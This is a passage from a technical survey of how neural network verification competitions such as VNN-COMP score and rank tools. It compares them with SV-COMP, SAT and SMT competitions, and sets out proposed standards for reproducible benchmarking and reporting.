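The penalty is always 150 points, but its effect on the final score depends on the benchmark. On ACAS Xu in 2023, α,β-CROWN solved 185 of the 186 instances, more than any tool except nnenum, and gave one wrong answer. The penalty lowered its benchmark score from 99.5 to 91.4 and put it fifth, behind three tools that solved fewer instances. On VGGNET16, an unscored benchmark with a large image classifier, it solved 14 instances, more than any other tool, and again gave one wrong answer. The penalty left it with −10 points and a benchmark score of zero, while nnenum scored 100 for solving 12.

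A single mistake can therefore deduct 8 points on one benchmark and all 100 on another. This difference makes little sense if the penalty is meant to reflect how dangerous an unsound verifier is, because a false proof is no worse on a benchmark with few solvable instances. Deducting a fixed amount from the final score for each wrong answer would treat all mistakes equally. But mistakes often share a cause, so a fixed deduction would penalize the same bug many times.

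The floor at zero limits how much wrong answers on one benchmark can lower a tool's total. On the traffic-sign benchmark in 2023, NeuralSAT had 35 wrong answers and no correct ones, for −5,250 points, while the best tool had 420. Without the floor, NeuralSAT's benchmark score would have been −1,250, enough to drop it from fourth place overall to last of seven. With the floor, it scored zero, the same as a tool that had not entered.

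### Counting instances or benchmarks

Scaling every benchmark to 100 can reverse the order that a simple count of solved instances would give. In this invented example, neither tool makes any mistakes:

| | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Total solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 1,000 | 5 | 1,005 | 100 + 50 = 150 |
| Tool B | 900 | 10 | 910 | 90 + 100 = 190 |

A solves 95 more instances in total, but B wins by 40 points, because five instances on the second benchmark are worth as much as 500 on the first.

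The value of an instance varies almost as much between real benchmarks. The safeNLP benchmark has 1,080 instances, nearly a third of the main track in 2026. If the best tool solves them all, each is worth 0.09 points in the final score. On Challenging Certified Training, where the best tool solved 38 instances, each is worth 2.6 points, about 28 times as much.

This difference is justified because each benchmark is capped at six hours, so proposers of quick problems can include many instances and proposers of slow ones only a few. The 1,080 safeNLP instances at 20 seconds each add up to exactly six hours, as do the 60 instances of Challenging Certified Training. A simple count would give safeNLP 18 times the weight of the other benchmark merely because its time limits are shorter.

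Weighting benchmarks equally also distorts the ranking. If only one tool scores on a benchmark, it gets 100 points however few instances it solves. In 2023, α,β-CROWN was the only tool to score on the power-grid benchmark, where it solved 19 instances. The same ability can also count more than once when benchmarks are related. For example, the relusplitter benchmark takes instances from ACAS Xu and three other older benchmarks and rewrites the networks to make them harder to verify, but ACAS Xu is also scored separately.

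A verifier's total score also depends on how many benchmarks it can handle. FastBATLLNN, a 2023 entrant, works only on one special type of network. It solved all 32 instances of the benchmark made for that type but finished last, with 100 points. Its low rank is not evidence that it is a poor choice for those networks.

### Fifth place in 2025 and 2026

The results from 2025 and 2026 show how often count and score disagree in practice. Under the exact check in 2025, the lower half of the table looked like this:

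| Tool | Instances solved | Benchmarks entered (of 16) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 1,101 | 15 | 796.4 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 11 | 740.3 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 9 | 593.3 |

NNV solved the fewest instances of the seven tools but finished fifth by score. It averaged 53 points per benchmark entered, compared with 67 for nnenum, but it entered four more benchmarks. The other six tools rank in the same order by instances solved and by score. With the tolerance for near misses, NNV was sixth on both measures, so the size of the disagreement between the two rankings also depended on the check.

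In 2026 the effect was reversed for Bright, which solved 2,048 instances, the fifth-highest count, but finished seventh with 1,000.5 points. Two tools that solved fewer instances finished ahead of it: NNV solved 1,991 and scored 1,149.5, and CORA solved 1,776 and scored 1,055.5. Bright averaged 91 points per benchmark but entered only 11 of the 24. NNV averaged about 61 on 19 benchmarks, and CORA about 81 on 13. The only other tools whose order differed between instances solved and score were SuperSimple and ACT, which were seven instances apart.

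NNV's place reflects that it could attempt more kinds of problem, and Bright's count reflects that it did very well on a few large benchmarks. A reader choosing a tool would learn more from the scores on benchmarks that resemble their own problem. The first four places were the same by count and by score in both years.

### Rankings that depend on a third tool

A tool's score on each benchmark is a percentage of the best tool's result, so the order of two tools can depend on which others enter. Suppose A solves 10 instances on one benchmark and 5 on another, while B solves 6 and 8. If they are the only entrants, A leads by 162.5 to 160. If a tool C also enters and solves 20 and 8, B leads A by 130 to 112.5.

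| Tool | Solved | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 5 | 100 + 62.5 = 162.5 | 50 + 62.5 = 112.5 |
| B | 6 and 8 | 60 + 100 = 160 | 30 + 100 = 130 |
| C | 20 and 8 | – | 200 |

Neither tool's results have changed, but B is now ahead of A because C raised the maximum on the benchmark where A was strong but just equalled it on the one where B was strong.

This effect could have decided the close contest of 2021. α,β-CROWN had the most points on the residual networks, where ERAN also competed and OVAL did not. If the published benchmark scores are recalculated without α,β-CROWN and the time bonuses are left unchanged, ERAN's total rises by about 48 points and OVAL's by about 30. The published scores use the separate overhead for each mode, so the figures would differ somewhat under the other correction, but ERAN's relative gain of about 18 points is far larger than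 OVAL's lead of 0.9.

One tool's presence can change the order of the others only when their scores are close. In 2023, α,β-CROWN solved 194 instances of the database benchmark and the next tool solved 83, so its presence lowered every other tool's score there by more than half. Yet removing it from all ten benchmarks, with the same answers counted as wrong, leaves the other six tools in the same order.

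The organisers could avoid the problem by dividing each tool's points by the number of instances in the benchmark instead of by the best tool's points. A tool's score would then not depend on how many instances the others solved, although their counterexamples could still refute its answers. However, a benchmark on which every tool fails on most instances would hardly affect the ranking, so developers would have less reason to work on the hardest problems.

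### First place

α,β-CROWN came first in every alternative ranking that the organisers published. In 2021 it led with both overhead corrections, and in 2025 with both checks of counterexamples. The 2023 report by Brix and colleagues also has two rankings. The rules that year asked for both the input and the network's output in each counterexample file, but several tools left the output out or gave a wrong one. The organisers decided to ignore the submitted outputs and compute their own. If they had penalised these tools instead, PyRAT would have dropped from third place to fifth, with 276.6 points. α,β-CROWN would have lost 100 points and still led Marabou by 830.9 to 531.6.

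α,β-CROWN's lead was so stable because it came from many benchmarks. In 2023 it was best or joint best on eight of the ten, so it would have won under almost any reasonable weighting of them.

The 2026 result was closer. α,β-CROWN averaged 97.7 points per benchmark and Vibecheck 94.9. If rivals had refuted two of α,β-CROWN's 38 credited answers on Challenging Certified Training, it would have scored 60 points there instead of 380. Scores on that benchmark would then have been scaled relative to Vibecheck's 330, and Vibecheck would have won the competition by 2,291.8 points to 2,262.2. Two refuted answers on safeNLP would have lowered α,β-CROWN's total by about three points.

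## Methods from SAT, SMT and software verification competitions

Many methods from competitions between automatic provers in three older fields would also work for neural network verifiers. The SAT Competition ranks SAT solvers, which decide whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. SMT-COMP ranks SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which do the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic or other theories. SV-COMP ranks software verifiers, which try to prove that a program has some property, such as never reading outside an array, or to find a run that violates it.

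### Scoring when the answers are known

*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the 15th SV-COMP, which had 74 verifiers and about 38,000 tasks. Each task consists of a program, a property and the expected verdict, so the organisers can recognise a wrong proof even if no other tool contradicts it. Participants can challenge an expected verdict they think is wrong.

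| Verdict | Points if correct | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | 2 | −32 |
| Violated | 1 | −16 |

Under these rules, guessing "holds" raises the expected score only if the property has more than a 94% chance of being true (32/34). In VNN-COMP the threshold drops when other verifiers fail to find counterexamples to false properties, but in SV-COMP it stays at 94% as long as the expected verdicts are right. VNN-COMP could score this way on benchmarks with planted counterexamples or known answers, but for most realistic networks nobody knows the answer in advance.

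SV-COMP deducts twice as many points for a wrong proof as for a false alarm, which makes sense because a user can often check an alarm but may never discover that a proof was wrong. It also gives twice as many points for a correct proof as for a correct violation. This two-to-one weighting would matter less for VNN-COMP than the ten-to-one rule in the VeriStable paper. For example, on the 2026 CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV would pass both PyRAT and Bright only if a proof were worth more than 5.25 counterexamples.

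### Normalised categories

SV-COMP groups its tasks into categories and gives each category equal weight. If a tool scores sᵢ points in a category with nᵢ tasks, its combined score over k categories is

(s₁/n₁ + … + sₖ/nₖ) × (n₁ + … + nₖ)/k.

The second factor is the same for every tool, so only the points per task affect the order. In 2026 UAutomizer won the overall ranking for C programs with 31,472 points, although it solved 16,550 tasks and the runner-up, CPAchecker, solved 21,632. CPAchecker led by 4,623 points in the largest category, but that category has 14,375 tasks, so the lead was only 0.32 points per task. UAutomizer led by 1,464 points in the program-termination category, which has 2,146 tasks, or 0.68 points per task. Simply adding the six category scores would put CPAchecker first, by 30,780 to 29,363.

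Unlike VNN-COMP, SV-COMP divides scores by the number of tasks rather than by the best tool's points, so one verifier's score cannot change the relative order of two others. Negative scores also count in full. Infer, which reported many wrong results, ended with −131,447 points in the largest category. VNN-COMP could adopt both rules without changing how it runs the tools.

SV-COMP also reruns tools whose developers no longer take part, but leaves them out of the official ranking. In 2026, these were 29 of the 74 tools. Two of them, VeriAbs and VeriAbsL, scored 14,056 and 14,404 points in the largest category, more than the 12,866 scored by the official winner, CPAchecker. The organisers let inactive tools use an older format for the evidence behind their proofs. Rerunning past entrants would help VNN-COMP measure progress on the same machines, although nobody would have tuned the old tools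 for the new benchmarks.

### Score-based quantile plots

A cactus plot leaves out wrong answers. SV-COMP's score-based quantile plot accounts for them by using points instead of solved instances on the horizontal axis. Each tool's curve starts at the sum of its penalties, moves right with each correct answer, from the fastest to the slowest, and ends at the tool's final score. The height of the curve shows the running time.

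In a quantile plot using VNN-COMP's scoring rules, the curve for a tool with 30 correct answers and one wrong one would start at −150 and end at 150. The curve for a tool with 20 correct answers and no wrong ones would start at 0 and end at 200, putting it 50 points ahead. A cactus plot would instead show the first tool ahead by ten instances. VNN-COMP could draw a quantile plot for each benchmark from the data it already collects.

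### Proofs and witnesses

A satisfying assignment is as easy to check as a counterexample, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" is hard to check, like a verdict of "holds". The main track of the SAT Competition therefore requires solvers to give a proof with each "unsatisfiable" answer, and a separate program checks the proof. The proof is a list of new clauses, each of which the checker confirms by simple steps. For example, given the four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b", the first line of the proof could be the clause "a". To check it, the program assumes that a is false. The first two clauses then require b to be both true and false, so a must be true. But if a is true, the last two clauses also require b to be both true and false, so no assignment satisfies all four.

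These steps involve no rounding, whereas a proof about a network contains thousands of inequalities between decimal numbers. SV-COMP's witnesses may be easier to adapt. A witness for a proof contains hints, such as conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop. A second tool, the validator, uses them to repeat the proof. In 2026 a verifier had up to 15 minutes of CPU time per task, and a validator had five minutes to check a witness for a proof. The organisers cut the validators' limit from 15 minutes to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original task is to verify.

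In categories that require witnesses, a correct verdict earns points only if a validator confirms the witness. ESBMC-kind, which came second in the largest category, received points for 7,273 tasks there but none for another 2,456 correct answers because no validator confirmed their witnesses. Validators also make mistakes. MetaVal, the highest-scoring validator of proofs in that category, wrongly confirmed 17 witnesses.

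SV-COMP does not yet require witnesses for proofs in its categories on arrays and floating-point numbers, and a neural network written in C relies heavily on both. A witness format for branch and bound could be simple, though. The verifier would list which ReLU it split at each step, and the validator would compute bounds for the final cases. With 100,000 cases, the list would take up roughly half a megabyte, compared with 4 GB for the full proof in the earlier example. The validator would not have to solve the intermediate problems or choose the splits, but its bounds would have to be about as tight as the verifier's. It would also need its own code to compute them, since a validator that used the verifier's library could repeat the same bug.

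### Measuring time and memory

Programs that start other programs are hard to measure. The usual Linux command for timing a program includes a child process's CPU time only if the parent waits for the child to finish. *Reliable benchmarking* (Beyer, Löwe and Wendler, 2017) reports that, for this reason, the first CPU times at SV-COMP in 2013 for a verifier that combined several analyses were much too low, and that the organisers discovered the error only by chance. Similarly, if a memory limit applies to each process separately, a tool with ten processes can use ten times as much memory as the rules allow.

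Beyer and colleagues wrote BenchExec to prevent such errors. It uses control groups, a Linux kernel feature. Every process that a tool starts stays in the same group, and BenchExec measures and limits the CPU time and memory of the whole group. It also gives each run fixed processor cores and its own temporary files. SV-COMP, the SAT Competition and SMT-COMP all use BenchExec.

To measure how much simultaneous runs interfere with each other, the researchers ran CPAchecker on 4,011 C programs under different conditions on a machine with two eight-core processors. They then added up the CPU time for the 2,414 programs it could solve.

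| Change in conditions | CPU time (rounded) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs share one physical core | 16 h to 25 h | 53% |
| Eight runs on one processor instead of one | 16 h to 20 h | 22% |
| The same, with automatic clock speed | 13 h to 18 h | 39% |
| Runs use memory attached to the other processor | 23 h to 24 h | 6.8% |

Beyer and colleagues warn that these effects would differ in size for other tools and machines. The effects are still large enough to matter for published comparisons. For example, *PEREGRiNN* reports that its tool is 1.25 times as fast as nnenum, and running one tool on a busier machine could create or hide a speed difference of that size. The number of solved instances is less sensitive to such disturbances.

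Runs can also interfere with each other by stopping processes or leaving files behind. In *Reliable Benchmarking*, Wendler, Beyer and Löwe (2026) show part of an SV-COMP entrant's start script that stops every process named after certain solvers. The developers meant to clean up after their own tool, but without isolation the script would also stop those solvers in any other run on the same machine. Another tool took ten seconds longer to start on some machines because of files left by earlier runs, and its developers had not noticed. A delay like that would also distort VNN-COMP's correction for overhead.

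GPUs are the main obstacle to using BenchExec for neural network verifiers. Beyer and colleagues restrict their method to tools that compute only on the CPU, because GPUs vary too much and have no common interface for measurement. The 2026 checklist by Wendler and colleagues has no item for GPUs. BenchExec could still isolate the CPU side of a run, but researchers would have to measure the GPU's time and memory separately.

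The same problem affects SMT-COMP's separate rankings for sequential and parallel performance. The sequential ranking limits CPU time, while the parallel ranking limits wall-clock time. For verifiers that run only on CPUs, the two rankings would help separate verifiers with efficient algorithms from those that merely use many cores. A verifier that does most of its work on a GPU would look far too efficient in the sequential ranking, since CPU time doesn't include that work.

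### Statistical rankings with timeouts

The SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, which counts an unsolved instance as twice the time limit. A PAR-2 score doesn't show whether a lead could be due to chance. Mladen Nikolić (2010) addressed this in *Statistical Methodology for Comparison of SAT Solvers* by testing solvers on shuffled versions of each formula. Renaming the variables or reordering the clauses doesn't change the problem, but it can greatly change how long a solver takes. This gives each solver a range of running times for each formula, which can be compared using a statistical test that allows for timeouts.

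Researchers could similarly shuffle the units in a network's hidden layer. The network would compute the same function in exact arithmetic, but a verifier might split its ReLUs in a different order. The new order can also change rounding, so a borderline counterexample might no longer violate the property. Shuffling would show how much a result depends on the order of the units, but it would require many more runs.

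Allen Van Gelder (2011) proposed a simpler method in *Careful Ranking of Multiple Solvers with Timeouts and Ties*. It compares solvers in pairs. The faster solver wins an instance, unless the times are close or both solvers time out, in which case they tie. If one solver wins many more instances than the other, the difference is unlikely to be chance, by much the same reasoning as in McNemar's test. A third solver can't affect the result for a pair, but the pairs may not add up to a ranking:

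| Instance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 40 s | 90 s |
| 2 | 90 s | 10 s | 40 s |
| 3 | 40 s | 90 s | 10 s |

Here A beats B on two of the three instances, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so the pairwise results form a cycle. Van Gelder applied the method to the 2009 SAT Competition and found such a cycle only among low-ranking solvers.

His method would also work for neural network verifiers if researchers counted wins by network, since instances that share a network are not independent.

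### The virtual best solver and the value of each tool

A ranking also doesn't show whether the lower-placed tools can solve anything that the winner can't. Researchers in these fields often compare tools with the virtual best solver, a hypothetical tool that uses the fastest real tool on each instance and so solves every instance that at least one of them solves. A tool's marginal contribution to this solver is the number of instances that only that tool solves.

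Marginal contribution can seriously undervalue a tool. Suppose A and B solve the same eight instances and C solves two others. A and B have a marginal contribution of zero, because either can replace the other, while C has a marginal contribution of two. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could join the group. For counts of solved instances, this is the same as splitting one point per instance equally among the tools that solve it. A and B then get four points each and C gets two.

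König, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn used both measures in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, which is also a chapter of König's thesis. They collected 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 networks from earlier papers and public repositories. They tested eight complete verifiers that had either placed in the top five of VNN-COMP in 2021 or 2022 or worked with DNNV, a program that translates networks and properties for different tools. The five CPU-based tools ran through DNNV with one core and 3 GB of memory. The three GPU-based tools ran without DNNV on graphics cards with 11 GB of memory. Every tool had one hour per instance.

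The table gives results for ReLU networks at a radius of 0.012, with 2,500 instances per data set. The researchers calculated contributions separately for CPU-based and GPU-based tools. BaBSB is an early branch-and-bound verifier, and BaDNB is a later one from the OVAL team.

| Tool | MNIST: solved | Only this tool | Shapley value | CIFAR-10: solved | Only this tool | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
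| VeriNet (CPU) | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 31 | 330 |
| nnenum (CPU) | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 8 | 28 |
| Marabou (CPU) | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 0 | 117 |
| Neurify (CPU) | 871 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 119 | 411 |
| BaBSB (CPU) | 358 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 86 |
| α,β-CROWN (GPU) | 2,247 | 0 | 966 | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
| MN-BaB (GPU) | 2,103 | 18 | 903 | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |
| BaDNB (GPU) | 1,188 | 8 | 440 | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |

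α,β-CROWN solved the most MNIST instances of any tool but has a marginal contribution of zero, because MN-BaB or BaDNB also solved each of them. Its Shapley value is the highest in the group, which is a much better description of its strength.

König and colleagues conclude that the verifiers strongly complement each other and that no single algorithm represents the state of the art. The counts support the second claim better than the first. α,β-CROWN solved 97% of the 2,308 MNIST instances that at least one GPU-based tool solved, and BaDNB solved 99% of the 2,364 such CIFAR-10 instances. Using the best GPU-based tool for each data set would therefore solve nearly as many instances as using all of them, but using α,β-CROWN for both would solve only 87% of the combined total.

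Networks with other activation functions show a larger contrast. On MNIST networks with tanh units, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 319. On CIFAR-10 networks with tanh units, VeriNet solved none and α,β-CROWN solved 497. Some of these differences come from the software rather than the proof methods. MN-BaB returned errors on the tanh networks, and both MN-BaB and α,β-CROWN stopped with errors, mostly unexplained, on some of the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks. When the memory limit was raised from 3 GB to 30 GB, nnenum solved few additional instances and ran into timeouts instead of memory failures.

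A real combination of tools also has to divide its time between them. When VeriNet and nnenum each had half an hour per MNIST instance, together they solved 1,817 instances, only 18 more than VeriNet solved in a full hour. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, 48 more than Neurify alone. SV-COMP excludes a combination of existing tools from its official ranking if one of the components could have produced each result alone. That rule would be hard to apply in VNN-COMP, where many leading verifiers already combine several published methods.

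### CPU and GPU tools at equal cost

König also compared the two groups at equal cost. The cloud machine he chose to represent the GPU setup cost 46.9 times as much per hour as the one for the CPU setup, so he cut the GPU-based tools' time limit from an hour to about 77 seconds. α,β-CROWN still solved 2,245 of the MNIST ReLU instances, two fewer than with the full hour. BaDNB solved 2,217 instances on CIFAR-10, 115 fewer than before but still far more than any CPU-based tool. The GPU-based tools were usually better value for the money.

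Over all nine radii, however, Marabou had the largest marginal contribution of the eight tools on MNIST ReLU networks. König describes the comparison as illustrative because the prices are for different hardware from his. The Shapley values in this part also appear to be wrong. nnenum solved 1,754 of the 2,500 MNIST instances at a radius of 0.012, so its Shapley value would be at least 8.8% even if the seven other tools had solved them all, but the table lists 3%.

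### Tuned tools on fewer networks

König's reanalysis of the 2022 competition by network type, however, found that α,β-CROWN dominated the other two GPU-based tools, MN-BaB and VeriNet (which used a GPU that year). Neither MN-BaB nor VeriNet solved any instance that both other GPU-based tools missed. Among all the tools, though, Marabou was the only one to solve 36 of the instances in the category for convolutional and residual networks, while α,β-CROWN was the only one to solve 15.

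König attributes the difference mainly to his larger and more varied set of 79 networks, since the competition used only 17 to test local robustness. Tuning is another plausible explanation, because the developers had tuned their tools for the competition's benchmarks, while König used the default settings. Running the tuned tools on all 79 networks would help separate the two explanations, but the developers would first need to tune them for the networks they had not seen.

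SV-COMP also lets developers tune their tools to the evaluation tasks. During its training phase, the organisers repeatedly run each tool on the public tasks and show the results to the developers, who can submit an improved version. The final evaluation uses the same tasks, except those the organisers remove. But SV-COMP has tens of thousands of programs, so fitting a tool to individual tasks probably helps less than it does on a VNN-COMP benchmark with only two networks.

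Marginal contributions also need a check for wrong answers, because a false "holds" result that no other tool reports counts as a unique success. Marabou's unreliable answers on the ViT benchmark in 2023 would have given it a large marginal contribution, even though they were evidence of a bug.

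## Proposed standards for reproducible reporting

Someone who doubts a published ranking can repeat a run, using the same tool version, settings, instances and type of machine. They can also try to reproduce the result on a different machine or replicate the finding on new instances.

If a paper reports that tool A solved 62 of 100 instances and tool B solved 56, repeating the runs should give the same counts, except where an instance comes close to the time limit or depends on a random attack. On a faster machine, the counts might be 70 and 61, but A should still lead. On 100 new images, A might lose its lead if the original sample happened to favor it. A result that passes one of these tests may fail the next. Wu described counterexamples from 2025 that were valid on one machine but not on another, so a verdict can be repeatable without being reproducible.

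The competition's archives already allow one test of repeatability. NeuralSAT's 2025 and 2026 entries used the same commit (one exact version of the code) and ran on the same type of machine. For any benchmark whose instances and time limits stayed the same, anyone can compare the two result files line by line. Any differences would have to come from chance, newer versions of NeuralSAT's libraries, or changes in how the organisers ran it.

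### The VNN-COMP pipeline

In 2021 the organisers spent two weeks running the tools themselves, according to Bak and colleagues. Many installations needed debugging with the team that had written the tool. In 2022 the organisers automated the process, which Brix and colleagues describe:

1. A team enters the address of its code repository, a commit and a script for steps such as fetching a licence.
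2. The system starts a new cloud machine and runs the team's installation script.
3. If the installation succeeds, the system runs the tool on the chosen benchmarks.
4. The team can follow the output live on a website, and the system shuts the machine down at the end.

Teams could test for free, as often as they liked, on the machine types used in the final evaluation. This process makes runs much easier to repeat, because a tool that installs itself on an empty machine no longer depends on its developer's computer.

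VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* website asks benchmark proposers for seeded scripts, which outsiders can use for replication. These scripts usually draw new images or regions rather than new networks.

Since 2025, teams have been able to publish four- to six-page papers about their tools or benchmarks in the proceedings of the Symposium on AI Verification. Kaulen and colleagues report that members of the tool teams reviewed these papers in 2025. Such reviewers know the subject well, but they are also judging their rivals. Repeating a run still requires the code and settings, although a short paper can explain the method.

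The code for VNN-COMP's 2022 pipeline is public but hard to reuse. Its description warns that "some magic is required to start the webserver" and that the list of required packages may be incomplete. In 2026 the organisers published their current platform, which runs the same procedure in a Docker container (a package that contains a program and the software it needs) on a laboratory's own server. Ladner and colleagues explain that running every submission on rented machines had become expensive.

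### Rescoring a published ranking

Rescoring requires no verifier or GPU, because the organisers publish each tool's result file and the scoring program. In VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results*, one ACAS Xu line in nnenum's file lists the network, the property, the verdict "holds" and a running time of 7.374 seconds. The program subtracts nnenum's overhead of 1.0 second, which leaves about 6.4 seconds. nnenum gets 10 points for the answer and 2 for the fastest time. Venus 2, the second fastest at 10.5 seconds, gets 11 points in total.

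To rescore the whole competition, an outsider would do the following:

1. Run the scoring program without changes and check that the totals match the published ones.
2. Change one rule. In the 2021 program, one setting determines how to resolve contradictory verdicts and another how to subtract overhead.
3. Run the program again and compare the order of the tools.

An outsider can also undo corrections that the organisers made after presenting the results. For example, they removed the results of the tool RPM on the mnistfc benchmark because they found a bug in how RPM read the property files. The line of code they quote for this removal spells the benchmark "minstfc". If the program contains the same misspelling and the result files don't, the line has no effect, which anyone with the files can check.

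The raw files are also useful because the reports contain mistakes. Ladner and colleagues credit Vibecheck with 25 benchmarks in a track that has only 24. They place ml4acopf in the main track in one table and in the second track in another. They also list a total time limit of 15 hours for LinearizeNN, although the rules allow six.

Rescoring takes every "holds" verdict as given unless a counterexample refutes it, so it can correct the arithmetic but not the verifiers.

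### Rerunning the tools

To test the verdicts themselves, an outsider has to run the tools again. For the 2026 competition, this would involve these steps:

1. Take the tool's repository and commit from the report, and the networks, properties and time limits from the benchmark repository.
2. Rent the same type of machine, or set up the open platform on another one.
3. Get the necessary licences and run the installation script.
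4. Run the tool on trivial networks to measure its overhead, and adjust the time limits.
5. For each instance, run the team's preparation script and then its execution script.
6. Check the counterexamples with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, the version that the organisers used, and compare the verdicts with the published ones.

Twelve of the 13 tool descriptions in the 2026 competition report give a commit, but the description of the winner, α,β-CROWN, gives only the address of a repository made for that year's competition. If the team changes that repository later, outsiders will have to work out which version the organisers ran. The submission system has asked for a commit since 2022, so the organisers could probably publish that commit.

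The time limits in the main track add up to 132 hours, so rerunning all 13 tools would cost at most about $5,200 at the 2022 price. Rerunning a random tenth of the instances would cost about $40 per tool and would still reveal any widespread failure to reproduce the results.

### Containers and artifact evaluation

ARCH-COMP, a related competition, covers systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches, including vehicles steered by a neural network. Each team submits a Dockerfile (instructions for building a container) and scripts that run the tool. Holzinger and Ladner (2026) explain in *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* that the organisers run all the tools on the same hardware and copy submissions and results to a Git repository for long-term storage. They plan to extend automated evaluation to every category. Ladner (2025) described the same plan in *ARCH-COMP25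 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, so at least some categories still lacked automated evaluation a year later.

A container makes a run easier to repeat and to reproduce elsewhere, because the software stays the same when the machine changes. It doesn't contain the processor, the GPU or the GPU's driver, so running times and rounding can still differ. A Dockerfile may download newer libraries when someone rebuilds the container years later. Archiving the finished container avoids that problem, although a licence may forbid copying some of its contents.

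Making results repeatable does not make the choice of benchmarks fair. In *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*, Sasaki and colleagues publish the code behind their results for neural network controllers, but acknowledge that the choice of benchmarks was a compromise that may favour some tools.

Archiving is a weak point in VNN-COMP. The result repositories for 2022 and 2024 belong to the personal account of one organiser, who can rename or delete them. *VNN-COMP 2024 Report* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) links to the 2024 repository. The repositories for 2025 and 2026 belong to a shared account. SV-COMP goes further, with public archives of its tasks, its set-up, the tools and the evidence behind the tools' verdicts (Beyer and Strejček, 2025). CHC-COMP, a competition for solvers of a class of logical formulas, urged its 2025 participants to store their tools, with a licence and instructions, on Zenodo,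 a research archive that gives each upload a permanent identifier.

The nearest equivalent for individual papers is artifact evaluation, which verification conferences such as CAV and TACAS offer. Authors submit their program, data and instructions, usually in a container or virtual machine. A separate committee first checks that the package starts and then tries to regenerate the main results. Successful papers receive badges, such as one for a package that works or one for a package that others can reuse.

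Committee members have limited time and may not have the right GPU, so authors often provide a shortened experiment. König's study took about 16 CPU-years, which no reviewer could repeat in full. A badge is good evidence that the scripts run and produce results like those in the paper, but it is little evidence that the authors chose suitable settings for rival tools or that the findings would hold for other networks.

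### Recommendations and their uptake

König criticizes the lack of an agreed protocol for evaluating verifiers. Authors often don't explain how they chose the tools they compare with, so several methods are presented as the state of the art even though no one has compared them directly. He recommends using a representative and diverse set of networks. His own study shows how to justify the choice of tools. He lists twelve candidates, states his inclusion criteria and explains why he excluded each of the four he left out. For example, he excluded Reluplex because Marabou had replaced it.

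König also recommends reporting each tool's marginal contribution, which is what it adds to the other tools. VNN-COMP's summary statistics count solved instances, proofs, counterexamples and errors, but not marginal contributions. Anyone can calculate these from the public result files.

Brix and colleagues made several proposals for the competition itself in 2023:

| Proposal | Reason | State in 2026 |
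|---|---|---|
| Keep one hard benchmark from each year | New benchmarks make progress hard to measure | Many old benchmarks remain, but none has this role |
| Restrict tuning | Users struggle to choose settings | Teams may still tune for each benchmark |
| Require some false properties in every benchmark | A tool that always answers "holds" could go unnoticed | No such rule, and ViT has few false properties |
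| Give tools many properties at once, with a shared time limit | Users verify many properties of one network, and can gain by giving up early on hard ones | Still an idea for the future |
| Accept tools all year round | The ranking would stay up to date | The competition remains annual |

Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future competitions again include benchmarks for tracking progress, less tuning and stricter soundness checks. The main track now includes SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, which is some progress on soundness. Tuning may be harder to restrict because the rules are set in discussion with the teams, and those with the best-tuned tools would lose most.

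The repeated list is weak evidence of what the organisers are working on now, because parts of the text probably come from older reports. The same passage presents mandatory counterexamples as a 2026 achievement, but the competition has required them since 2022.

### What three leading teams report

The 2026 tool descriptions show what developers report when the organisers ask for a link, a commit, the hardware and the licences. These are the entries for the three highest-placed tools:

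| | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | not given | given | given |
| Source code | public | public | closed |
| Licence needed | Gurobi, for "certain benchmarks" | Gurobi | the developer's own |
| Precision | 32-bit or 64-bit | not given | safe against rounding on a CPU |
| Settings for each benchmark | not given | not given | not given |
| Random seed | not given | not given | not given |

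A reader can't tell from α,β-CROWN's entry which benchmarks used 64-bit arithmetic or Gurobi. The team was more exact in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, where it named mnistfc as the benchmark that needed Gurobi and OVAL21 as the one that needed CPLEX, another commercial solver.

The scripts in α,β-CROWN's competition repository probably contain the missing settings, but readers would have to search them for information that would fit in a short table.

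### Licences, closed source and old machines

The seven highest-placed tools of 2026 all need a commercial or proprietary licence for at least some benchmarks. Four use Gurobi, two (CORA and NNV) need MATLAB, and PyRAT has its own licence. The eighth-placed tool, n2v, needs none. The summary table in the 2026 report lists no licence for Vibecheck or Bright, although their own descriptions mention Gurobi.

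Academic users can often get these licences for free, and PyRAT's developers offer one for research. A company may have to pay, and anyone trying to repeat a run ten years later will depend on the vendor still supporting the old version.

A missing licence can also change a result without causing an error. According to NNV's *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP* documentation, the tool tries Gurobi first, then the free solver GLPK and then MATLAB's own solver. Someone without Gurobi could rerun the same commit with a different solver and get more timeouts. Recording which solver ran would reveal the difference.

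If a verifier is closed source, outsiders can repeat a run but can't find out why the verifier gave a particular answer. Checkable proofs would help most, since a checker doesn't need the verifier's code.

Machine types also disappear. In 2021 the tools without a GPU ran on r5.12xlarge, which is no longer among the competition's options. MN-BaB, which came second in 2022, ran on p3.2xlarge, which no team chose in 2025 or 2026. If Amazon withdraws that type, nobody will be able to rent one to repeat the run, though they could still try to reproduce it on a newer type. The organisers could make running times on the old and new types easier to compare by running a few unchanged tools on both before the old one disappears.

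### A reporting template

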